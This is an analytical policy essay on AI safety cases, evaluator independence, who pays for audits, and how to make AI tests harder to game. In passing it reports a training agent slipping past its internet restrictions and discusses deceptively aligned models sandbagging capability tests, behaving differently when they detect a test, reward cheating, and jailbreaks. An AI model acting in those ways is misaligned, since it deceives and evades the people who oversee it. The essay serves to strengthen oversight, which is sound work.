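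Auditors can check evidence other than test scores, such as when staff responded to an alert, which version of a model employees used, or what the training code rewarded. Testing bodies could therefore give credit for evidence about training, internal use and working practices as soon as auditors had the mandate and access to examine it. Research on model internals and alignment theory would still need better methods. A testing body that accepted a flattering account of that research in the meantime would make the mistake that the California report's approach is meant to avoid.

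### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers can use one to combine test results with other kinds of evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence that supports the arguments, and a scope that sets out the conditions in which the case holds.

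A developer writing a safety case begins with one claim and its scope. It divides the claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and keeps dividing until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Next to each piece of evidence, it records what could still be wrong. A reviewer can then object that the evidence is poor, that the sub-claims could all be true without adding up to the main claim, or that the developer left out an important doubt.

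The main claim about pathogens might be that, over the next six months, a novice who uses this product will get no meaningful help in making a pathogen. The table shows a short argument for this claim with two branches, each made up of three sub-claims. The main claim holds if either branch holds, but a branch holds only if all three of its sub-claims hold.

| Sub-claim | Evidence from tests | Other evidence | Remaining doubt |
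|---|---|---|---|
| A1. With its safeguards off, the model gives novices little help | Novice trial, expert probing | None | Too few participants to rule out a real effect |
| A2. The model has no hidden ability that the testers missed | Retraining on virology | Records of data filtering, analysis of internals | Methods for reading internals are immature |
| A3. The released model is the one the testers examined | None | Version and training records | The company keeps the records |
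| B1. The safeguards block almost all dangerous requests | Attacks on the safeguards | None | Someone may invent a new jailbreak |
| B2. Staff catch and fix whatever gets through in time | Practice drills | Monitoring logs, staffing, response times | Staff may be slower in a real emergency |
| B3. Nobody can use the model without its safeguards | Attempted break-ins | Security audit, access records | A skilled insider could steal the model |

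The developer needs evidence other than test results for A2, A3, B2 and B3, so it can't complete either branch with test results alone, even though the pathogen claim seems at first to depend only on how well the model answers biologists.

Suppose a reviewer thinks each sub-claim has a 5% chance of being false, and that the six doubts are independent. Each branch then fails with probability

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14.

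If no single mistake would defeat both branches, both fail with probability 0.14², or about 2%. But the biologists who designed the novice trial may also have advised the team that built the safeguards, and they may have overlooked the same route to a pathogen both times. If 3 percentage points of each branch's 14% come from a shared mistake like this, the chance that both fail rises to about 4%. These percentages would be personal judgements, since nobody has long records of such failures, as aircraft engineers do for theirs. Anthropic says that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, but a bound based on guesses may look more precise than it is.

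A safety case could change which work is worth doing. Suppose the company's security is poor, so the reviewer puts the doubt about B3 at 20%. Branch B then has a 28% chance of failing. Halving the doubt about security lowers this to 19%, while halving the doubt about the safeguards in B1 lowers it only to 26%. The developer gains most by working on the weakest part of its argument, which here is security, and no test of the model would detect that work.

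Work earns this credit only if it supports the safety case's main claim. The pathogen argument doesn't depend on whether users become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, so a developer would get no credit for studying that. Such work would count only if a regulator required a separate claim about social harm. Safety cases can therefore count work that has no accepted test, but they don't widen a testing body's mandate.

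### Four types of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories. An inability argument is that the system can't cause a catastrophe, as in branch A, which covers one kind of catastrophe. A control argument is that measures around the system would prevent a catastrophe even if the system is capable of harm, as in branch B. A trustworthiness argument is that the system wouldn't cause a catastrophe even though it could. A deference argument, meant for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

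Tests of outputs are most useful for showing that a model can't do a task, because a model that fails after a serious attempt to draw out its abilities probably can't do it. But inability arguments become weaker as models improve, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that developers of much more dangerous systems could argue instead that their safeguards work or that the system won't use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

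A trustworthiness argument would give the most weight to work that testers now overlook. A model that intends to deceive its developer would behave well in the tests, so good test results fit both a trustworthy model and a deceptive one. The developer would need evidence that training hadn't rewarded deception and that the model's internals showed no sign of it, along with a theoretical reason to expect its good behaviour to continue. No one can yet make this argument convincingly. An argument for deferring to AI advisers would be harder still, because someone would first have to show that the advisers were trustworthy.

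Some researchers in safety assurance, the field that develops safety cases for older industries, think safety cases for AI need better foundations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on methods from that field and works through a case study covering both deceptive alignment and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want only while this serves its own goals. It makes sense to treat the two dangers together, because such a model could deliberately do badly on a test of its ability to help with weapons and make an inability argument look sound.

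### Who uses safety cases now

AISI has done much to promote safety cases. Its definition requires an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application and environment, and Anthropic adopted that wording for its own work. AISI researchers have also worked with outside groups on outlines, including one for the claim that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks and another for the claim that a developer's controls would contain a model that tried to do harm. Anthropic calls its own safety cases sketches because they give the structure of an argument without most of the evidence. It says a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

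No law or testing agreement now in force requires a full safety case. The EU Code's report to the AI Office comes closest. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to an affirmative case.

The most ambitious proposal is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026). It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard.

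The proposed case has to cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, gives the details. The developer would find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. It would store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter. If staff did not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run would pause automatically.

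Tests of a finished model can't account for much of this work. Repairing a training task may leave no trace in the model's answers, and keeping a tamper-proof record doesn't change its score on a virology test. Under the guidelines, both would become part of the case for continuing a run. Senior leaders would also be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, which would give them some reason to care about working practices.

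However, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside the company or its public release, as The Indian Express points out. OpenAI filled part of this gap on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It also said it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and that these requirements slow its releases. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't show how often a review has held a model back.

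OpenAI's proposal is also weak evidence that testing bodies can redirect a developer's work, because none of them had demanded safety cases for training. OpenAI published its guidelines two months after the Hugging Face attack and days after an agent in training had slipped past its internet restrictions, so the company was most likely alarmed by its own models' behavior. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted the plan would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

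The outside assessors may provide a better test of the idea. OpenAI says their work will complement its safety cases. METR will make two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The research organisation Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo divides this question into four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

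Only the second of Apollo's claims is a conventional test result. Assessors need the training data and the developer's records of how it intervened to check the claim about training, and records of what models did for employees to check the claim about internal use. A tester given only a finished model for two weeks could not check either claim.

### When the safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod already had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the case as paperwork, and so missed a danger that a careful analysis could have caught.

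An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. If a company has released ten models without a disaster, its staff may expect the eleventh to be safe and write the safety case to fit that expectation. They will also be in a hurry. A reviewer who can check 20 pages a day would need 15 working days to read a 300-page case, but outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

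A developer can also limit its safety case to claims it can support. The pathogen case covers only a novice, one product and a period of six months. It could all be true even if the model greatly helped a trained biologist. A safety case may be sounder than a single test score and still mislead, because the developer chooses both the question and the evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* counts it as a benefit that developers can use the methods that suit their system, but that flexibility also makes this kind of selection possible.

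Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of trying to prove that there were none. A new name may not change much, but it addresses the main weakness, which is that people who have to argue that a system is safe have little reason to look hard for evidence that it isn't.

OpenAI's guidelines give that job to another member of the team, who looks for holes in the safety case, makes a separate estimate of the risk and writes a dissent report. The people running the training must reply to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If three leaders each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one of them spotted it. The real figure would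 be lower, because they work for the same company, hear the same presentation and share a reason to keep to the schedule. Whoever writes the dissent report also has to keep working with the people they criticise.

Outside assessors can object more freely, but they may see less. Apollo can interview OpenAI staff whom the company has approved in advance, and its assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such assessments exist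 yet. These limits most weaken claims about working practices, because employees know which procedures their colleagues ignore.

The terms for publication are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then know that part of the argument lacked support, even if they didn't know what the employee had said.

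A safety case also has to expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. OpenAI's guidelines similarly require the company to immediately begin its plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. The Nimrod safety case relied on decades of earlier flights, and a rule like this would make it harder for an AI developer to rely on last year's model in the same way.

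OpenAI could make these safeguards much easier to judge by publishing how often a dissent report or a veto has changed or stopped a training run. If the count were still zero after dozens of runs, either every run was safe or the reviewers were missing faults, and an outside auditor could reread a few cases to see which.

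## Who writes the standards and pays for the tests?

Several of the rules AI developers now work under began as developers' own policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy built on an idea METR had helped develop, and other developers soon wrote similar policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising governments that they would publish such policies. The EU Code then required its signatories to write one, and American state laws made these policies binding on large developers.

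The EU Code and Illinois both keep the idea that a developer should decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous and then test for them. Both also leave the choice of thresholds to the developer. The EU Code includes the burden of proof as well, but Illinois lets the developer decide that matter. If a developer drops a commitment, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, an Illinois auditor has one fewer thing to check. Brundage and colleagues complain that companies often set the level of unacceptable risk very high in their frameworks and make vague claims about how well protections work, which leaves outsiders with little to verify.

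Still, companies weren't writing the law for themselves. METR isn't a developer, and few people elsewhere had tried to write such a rule when legislators looked for one. Influence also went from tester to developer when Anthropic adopted AISI's definition of a safety case. Some developers may not want to write the standards. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Lawfare's podcast that companies would love regulators to tell them which evaluations they need.

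When regulators don't specify which tests they want, companies guess. An evaluator interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) said that clients had started asking for red-teaming because they believed "that's what the regulators seem to care about". This is one person's remark, but it is rare direct evidence of an expected standard changing what companies pay for. Other interviewees called the choice of prominent benchmarks "close to arbitrary", since evaluators sometimes adopted a test just because the big developers used it. A developer can therefore influence a standard without lobbying, by publishing scores on a test that suits it until other people expect to see them.

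### What limited access does to the evidence

Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to give the British institute early access to their latest models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cites press reports from six months later suggesting that three of the four leading developers hadn't done so. Access has improved, but it still depends on an invitation. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He thinks this dependence leads to short testing windows and restricted access.

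Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model, down from weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 200. A tester who does 600 independent runs has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If five testers split those runs equally and work separately, each has only a 45% chance. Each could then truthfully report finding nothing, without the developer having hidden anything.

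Short deadlines also lead testers to choose tests that are quick and easy to run, even if everyone involved would prefer better evidence. Software can put a set of questions to a model overnight, while expert probing needs specialists, and some fields have only a few in the world. One independent evaluator told the Ada Lovelace Institute that automated tests cover more models but provide less information about each. NPR reports that SecureBio cut the scope of its Astra assessment to fit the few days it had.

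Money also affects which tests get built. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking test that required models to exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One frontier developer answered that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. That would be much cheaper, but a tester who doesn't know which flaws exist can't say how many the model missed.

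Testers who see only a model's outputs can't supply any other kind of evidence. They may also be testing a different version from the one the public gets, a danger that the Ada Lovelace Institute calls "bait-and-switch". The EU Code addresses part of the cost of testing by requiring developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Free access doesn't give evaluators more time if they have only four days.

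Developers and evaluators negotiate over what to publish. Brundage and colleagues say that the two sides almost always work under confidential, one-off contracts, whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model may soften a conclusion without being asked. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if reported selectively, and proposes that every audit report state who did the work, with what access, and who reviewed it. Readers could then see where to expect pressure on evaluators, though disclosure wouldn't remove it.

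Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers also gain from slightly frightening findings about what a model can do, because these advertise its power. Findings about how a model tends to behave, he says, are harder to explain and get less attention. He offers no data, and the incentive is probably weaker now that a high hacking score can bring early government scrutiny and more expensive safeguards. But if he is right, developers and journalists encourage evaluators to measure capabilities, which the official standards already favour.

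### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

AI evaluators get their money from philanthropy and from developers. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it uses their models without paying for all the computing power. According to NPR, METR disclosed that this arrangement and its access to unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship" with the companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff.

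In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's, which is far more than most outside testers get. But Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the use of its AI tools, and neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. A firm in this position could lose more than the fee for one evaluation if it reports an unwelcome finding. It might also favor evidence the client already has on file, such as written procedures and training records, because checking whether staff follow the procedures is slower and more likely to annoy people.

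There is little research on how such arrangements affect AI evaluations. The best evidence on paid auditors in general comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to hire a certified private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the state regulator. The rules required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors for false reports. Yet factories paid on average about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, which was less than it should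 have cost to take the samples, so many auditors were evidently not taking them all.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system. Each of these factories had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to do the work properly. Engineers from independent colleges then returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks and 35,000 for the worst quarter.

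Among factories under the old system, auditors reported 7% above the legal limit for airborne particles, while re-checks found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The same firms reported more honestly at factories under the new system than at their other clients, so the improvement did not come from better auditors taking the work. Auditors still seem to have invented some readings, since 39% of their particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with only 14% in the re-checks.

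Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. This pattern fits the regulator's behavior. It kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those slightly above it had less to fear from an honest report. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

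The experiment can't separate the effects of the package's parts, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But the bonus started for everyone at once, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe.

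A second team can repeat a test of an AI model's outputs, much as the engineers repeated a pollution reading, if it gets the same version of the model and enough time. Random assignment would be harder because there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world and most of them specialise, whereas Gujarat alone had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year. If a test needed a virologist, a clearing system might have only one candidate.

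The regulator's power also mattered. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories at least once. Honest reports gave factories a reason to clean up because the regulator might act on them. AI testing bodies mostly lack such power. The crash-test ratings suggest that publicity can sometimes replace it, but only if the evaluator is free to publish.

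The experiment also didn't address who writes the standard. The auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants against fixed limits, and the new system made them report those more truthfully, but it couldn't have revealed a pollutant that wasn't on the list. Likewise, a perfectly independent AI evaluator would give honest results, but only for what the standard requires it to test.

### Proposals for changing who pays

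The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse proposal would bring two of the Gujarat reforms to AI. A federal body would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to them. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, want Congress to set up this body because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own experts. The clearinghouse would also need to repeat some of the tests, since there is no evidence from Gujarat that assignment and central payment work without re-checks. The voluntary fee is a weakness because a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out, and if enough developers leave, the clearinghouse will have an incentive to keep the rest happy.

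Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, proposes a looser arrangement in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Government would set the outcomes that AI systems must achieve, licensed organisations would compete to verify them, and companies that opt in would get a trusted label and more legal certainty. Competition could bring in new methods and more staff. But if developers choose among the verifiers, this looks like Gujarat before the experiment, where certified auditors competed for clients and a reputation for leniency helped them win business. Licensing helps only if the government regularly checks the verifiers' results and revokes the licences of those that do poor work.

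A second proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), concerns Executive Order 14409, the voluntary federal scheme for testing models' hacking ability. In it, Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models reach it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first and that government agencies still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

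These centres have secure buildings and staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on the government. The Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, would choose them. They would probably be good at finding technical errors in a benchmark but less eager to say that their sponsor had set the wrong threshold. Another review would also take up some of the 30 days the order allows.

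Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers: insurers, a pool of money run by a regulator, large customers in sensitive industries, and an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence, and they mention few exceptions. But they think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk.

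That is true only up to the limit of the policy. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster, its insurance pays at most $1 billion, and an audit would halve the chance. On average, the audit would save the insurer $5 million a year and society as a whole $250 million. An insurer would therefore pay for much less auditing than the danger justifies, and would mostly want evidence about the ordinary accidents that lead to most of its claims. Two of the people who worked on the proposal belong to the AI Underwriting Company, and others work for evaluators that would gain from more auditing.

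A compulsory levy avoids this problem and is common in other industries. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that drug and financial companies already pay such fees, and that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year. A levy of 0.1% on developers with combined revenue of $150 billion would raise $150 million. Deciding who spends the money is harder. If an industry body hires the evaluators, developers still choose them collectively, though no longer individually.

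### The case for involving developers

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does. They can tell an evaluator that a test ran on the wrong settings or that a low score came from a software fault. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found errors that had misled much of the field. Brundage and colleagues propose a structured process for companies to correct factual mistakes in an audit without influencing its conclusions. People who have worked at AI companies are also among the best qualified to test models. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant with experience in nuclear power, told NPR that experts will probably have met the people they assess through work.

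Drug regulation shows how developers can help set standards without making the final decision. Companies help regulators choose the measures used in clinical trials, which keeps the requirements workable, but the regulator decides whether a drug may go on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks AI testing means little without the same power to block a release. That seems too strong, since voluntary testing has already led to repairs, but a developer's advice is easier to accept when someone else can overrule it.

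The White House has leaned towards leaving more of this to industry. "These people are not 12-year-olds," an official told Curi (2026) in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, adding that the leading companies first had to agree on what they wanted. The official is right that the companies have expertise, but that doesn't determine how cautious a standard should be, and competing companies will find it easiest to agree on requirements they all already meet.

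### Who counts as neutral?

Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies they test. Critics have also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long funded work on AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined the board after the investigation ended.

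The two complaints imply different biases. An evaluator who depends on a company might be too lenient, while one who entered the field out of fear of AI might be too alarmed. Neither complaint shows that a particular finding is wrong, and the biases don't necessarily cancel out in an evaluator with both ties. Leicht objects more specifically that the same donors often fund both evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations, so these groups are in effect campaigning for the evaluators' income. He considers this a political weakness more than a scientific one, and would prefer for-profit evaluators with no mission, working for governments or other bodies that have no stake in the business.

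Gujarat's auditors were private firms with no mission, and they still made up their readings, so the important part of Leicht's proposal is who hires the auditors. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. These reviewers would have plenty of expertise and no sympathy for the company under review. But a rival has a reason to exaggerate faults, and few companies would let a competitor look closely enough to find them.

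Gujarat's re-checks offer a more practical way to settle arguments about bias. For a random fifth of evaluations, a regulator could give the same model or records to a second group with different funders and different views about AI. If METR's findings were consistently milder or more alarming than the second group's, the difference would show up within a few dozen cases, and critics could discuss that evidence instead of an investigator's marriage.

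## How can tests and criteria be made harder to game?

Even an evaluator with no ties to a developer can report a misleadingly good result if the developer has trained its model on the test questions. Remedies range from hiding the questions to checking the evaluators. Many come from other industries, and hardly anyone has measured how AI developers respond to them, so this section's claims about their effects are mostly inference.

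### Keeping the questions unknown

A developer can't train its model to answer specific test questions if it doesn't know them. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, therefore keeps some prompts secret in its safety test for chatbots, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate*. The test covers 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, defamation and self-harm. Outside suppliers wrote the prompts, and MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool. Developers can ask for the practice set, but the official set, which MLCommons uses for grading, is confidential. MLCommons' contracts bar the suppliers from selling the same prompts to anyone else.

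MLCommons also hides the grader, a group of language models that together judge whether each answer is unsafe. A developer with a copy of the grader could use it to screen its own chatbot's answers and block any it judged unsafe. The chatbot would then get a perfect score while still giving unsafe answers that the grader misses.

Some prompts stay in reserve. MLCommons can swap them into the official set and look for signs that models have learned the old ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 1% of the old prompts unsafely, but 3% of 1,000 fresh ones. The standard error of the second figure is

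√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0054,

or about half a percentage point, so a two-point gap is unlikely to be chance. This check can expose a model that has memorised prompts. It can't expose one that has learned the suppliers' style, because the old and new prompts share it.

Secret questions also become less secret every time a tester uses them. MLCommons tests some chatbots over the internet, so its official prompts pass through the developers' computers. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent, but outsiders can't easily check whether developers keep this promise. A sealed computing environment would give better protection, because the developer couldn't see the questions and the tester couldn't copy the model. Anthropic and AISI have tried one, though only with small systems not in public use.

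Marker text, often called a canary, helps testers find out whether a model has trained on their material. A tester might put a random 20-digit number in the test files. If a later model can complete the number from its first ten digits, it has almost certainly trained on those files, since the chance of guessing the rest is 1 in 10 billion. Markers take almost no effort to add, and an honest developer can search for them to keep the test out of its training data. But a dishonest developer can delete the number and keep the questions, so markers are better at detecting accidental training on the test than deliberate cheating.

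Governments can go further and classify the whole test, as Executive Order 14409 does with the federal cyber benchmark. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that this stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. She objects that a developer's own staff who lack security clearance may not learn how the government judges their model. The order also gives Congress's audit office no role and doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. In drug approval and vehicle safety, by contrast, the government publishes criteria and keeps records that courts or outside experts can eventually review.

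Hickok's objection to secrecy is strongest for information that doesn't need to be secret. The exact tasks in a hacking test need protection, but the government could probably publish what kind of ability counts and how it chose the threshold without helping an attacker much. She also cites news reports that, days after the order, the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. That would hide the results as well as the questions, and hiding results doesn't stop developers from training on the test.

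A hidden question can still be too easy. On MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, several frontier models earned grades of "Good" or "Very Good" in standard use, but all the tested models did worse when testers tried to jailbreak them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The benchmark's original prompts imitate users who ask directly or use simple pretexts, not experts who adapt their attack to the model's replies. In a preliminary study described by Ghosh and colleagues, software that adapted in this way raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons now offers separate jailbreak tests.

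### Drawing the subjects at random

A developer that doesn't know the test questions may still know the subjects. If testers always examine biology and hacking, the developer can reallocate researchers to those subjects from others. A testing body can discourage this by choosing subjects at random and keeping the choice secret until the developer has finished its work.

Suppose there are ten hazard areas and the testing body has the staff to test three. An effort of e in one area costs the developer e²/2, and each unit of tested performance earns it 1. If the developer knows which three areas the testers will examine, it maximises e − e²/2 in each, so it chooses an effort of 1 in those three and does nothing in the other seven. If the testers instead draw the three areas at random and keep the draw secret, each area has a 30% chance of a test, so the developer maximises 0.3e − e²/2 and chooses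 an effort of 0.3 in all ten.

A mixed rule is also possible. The testers could always examine the most dangerous area and draw the other two from the remaining nine.

| Rule | Effort in each area | Total effort | Weakest area | Cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known list of three | 1 in three, 0 in seven | 3 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Secret draw of three | 0.3 in all ten | 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| One fixed, two drawn | 1 in one, 0.22 in nine | 3 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

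Total effort is the same under every rule, but the weakest area gets more of it under the secret draw than under the others. That matters because people trying to misuse an AI system can choose the area where its protections are worst. The draw also costs the developer less than a third as much as the known list, since in this model the first units of work in any area cost the least. A testing body could make up for the lower chance of a test by increasing the reward for work in the areas drawn. If each unit in a drawn area earned 3⅓ instead of 1, the developer would choose an effort of 1 in all ten areas.

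Schools provide some evidence that people neglect what they know won't be tested. *Assessments in Education* (2022), a review of research on school testing, describes a case in which rewards for test scores brought no improvement in untested subjects. Even in the tested subjects, most of the improvement came from test-specific skills and from pupils trying harder on test day. But according to the review, teaching to a test may be worthwhile if the test is well designed and covers what matters most.

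Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, worked out when it is better to announce what a test will cover. He compares testing to policing speeding. If the police have few patrols and keep their locations secret, the chance of a fine may be too small to slow anyone down. If they announce where the patrols are, drivers will at least slow down there. He concludes that incentives should be concentrated when the people they target find it hard to act, so pupils who find learning hard should be told exactly what the test requires.

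The same thing happens in the example if starting work in an area has a fixed cost of, say, 0.1 for hiring virologists. Under the secret draw, the developer can gain at most 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.3²/2 = 0.045 from an area before the fixed cost, so it does no work in any area. With a known list, it still gains 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from each of the three listed areas, so it does the work there. Concentrated effort is also better if a half-finished safeguard protects nobody, or if three areas account for nearly all the danger.

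A secret draw should suit a large developer better than a small one, because the large developer can probably afford the fixed costs. The mixed rule seems the most sensible for catastrophic risks, because few people would want to leave testing for biological weapons to chance. But any random draw is expensive for the testing body, which needs experts on call in all ten areas even though it will test only some. The body also has to draw again before any retest, or the developer will fix only the areas that the first draw exposed. No draw gives a developer a reason to work on hazards that aren't on the list.

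### Scoring rules that are harder to exploit

AILuminate's score is the percentage of unsafe answers, and a chatbot needs 0.1% or less for the top grade, "Excellent". A chatbot that refused every request would give no unsafe answers, so it could earn that grade while being useless. Hiding the prompts doesn't prevent this, because a model can refuse questions it has never seen. MLCommons discourages developers from using techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, and specifically bans tuning a chatbot to refuse the topics in its hazard categories. But this kind of tuning can be hard to tell apart from ordinary safety training.

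A paired measure makes it harder for a model to pass a safety test by refusing everything. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* gives each model one set of harmful prompts, which it should refuse, and one set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, which it should answer. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. A model that answers everything gets the same average, so a testing body should require a pass on each set separately.

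Paired measures take more work, because someone has to write and check a second set of prompts, and a small set gives an imprecise result. The published OR-Bench data have 150 prompts per set, so a score of 90% on one set has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Scoring can also be unreliable. OR-Bench's software checks for typical refusal phrases, so it would give a model credit for a vague, unhelpful answer that contained none of them. A better grader would check whether the answer was useful.

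Developers and testers can also game a result by choosing the measure that suits them once the results are in. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, for example, looks reassuring under one definition of meaningful help but not under another. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor writes down the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. The auditor could leave this plan with a third party until the work is finished, so that the developer can't prepare for the test.

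They also want auditors to be free to choose their own methods and change an audit's scope as it goes on. Without that freedom, a developer could restrict the audit to narrow tests it knows it will pass. A developer would also find it harder to tailor its work to a test if it couldn't predict the method.

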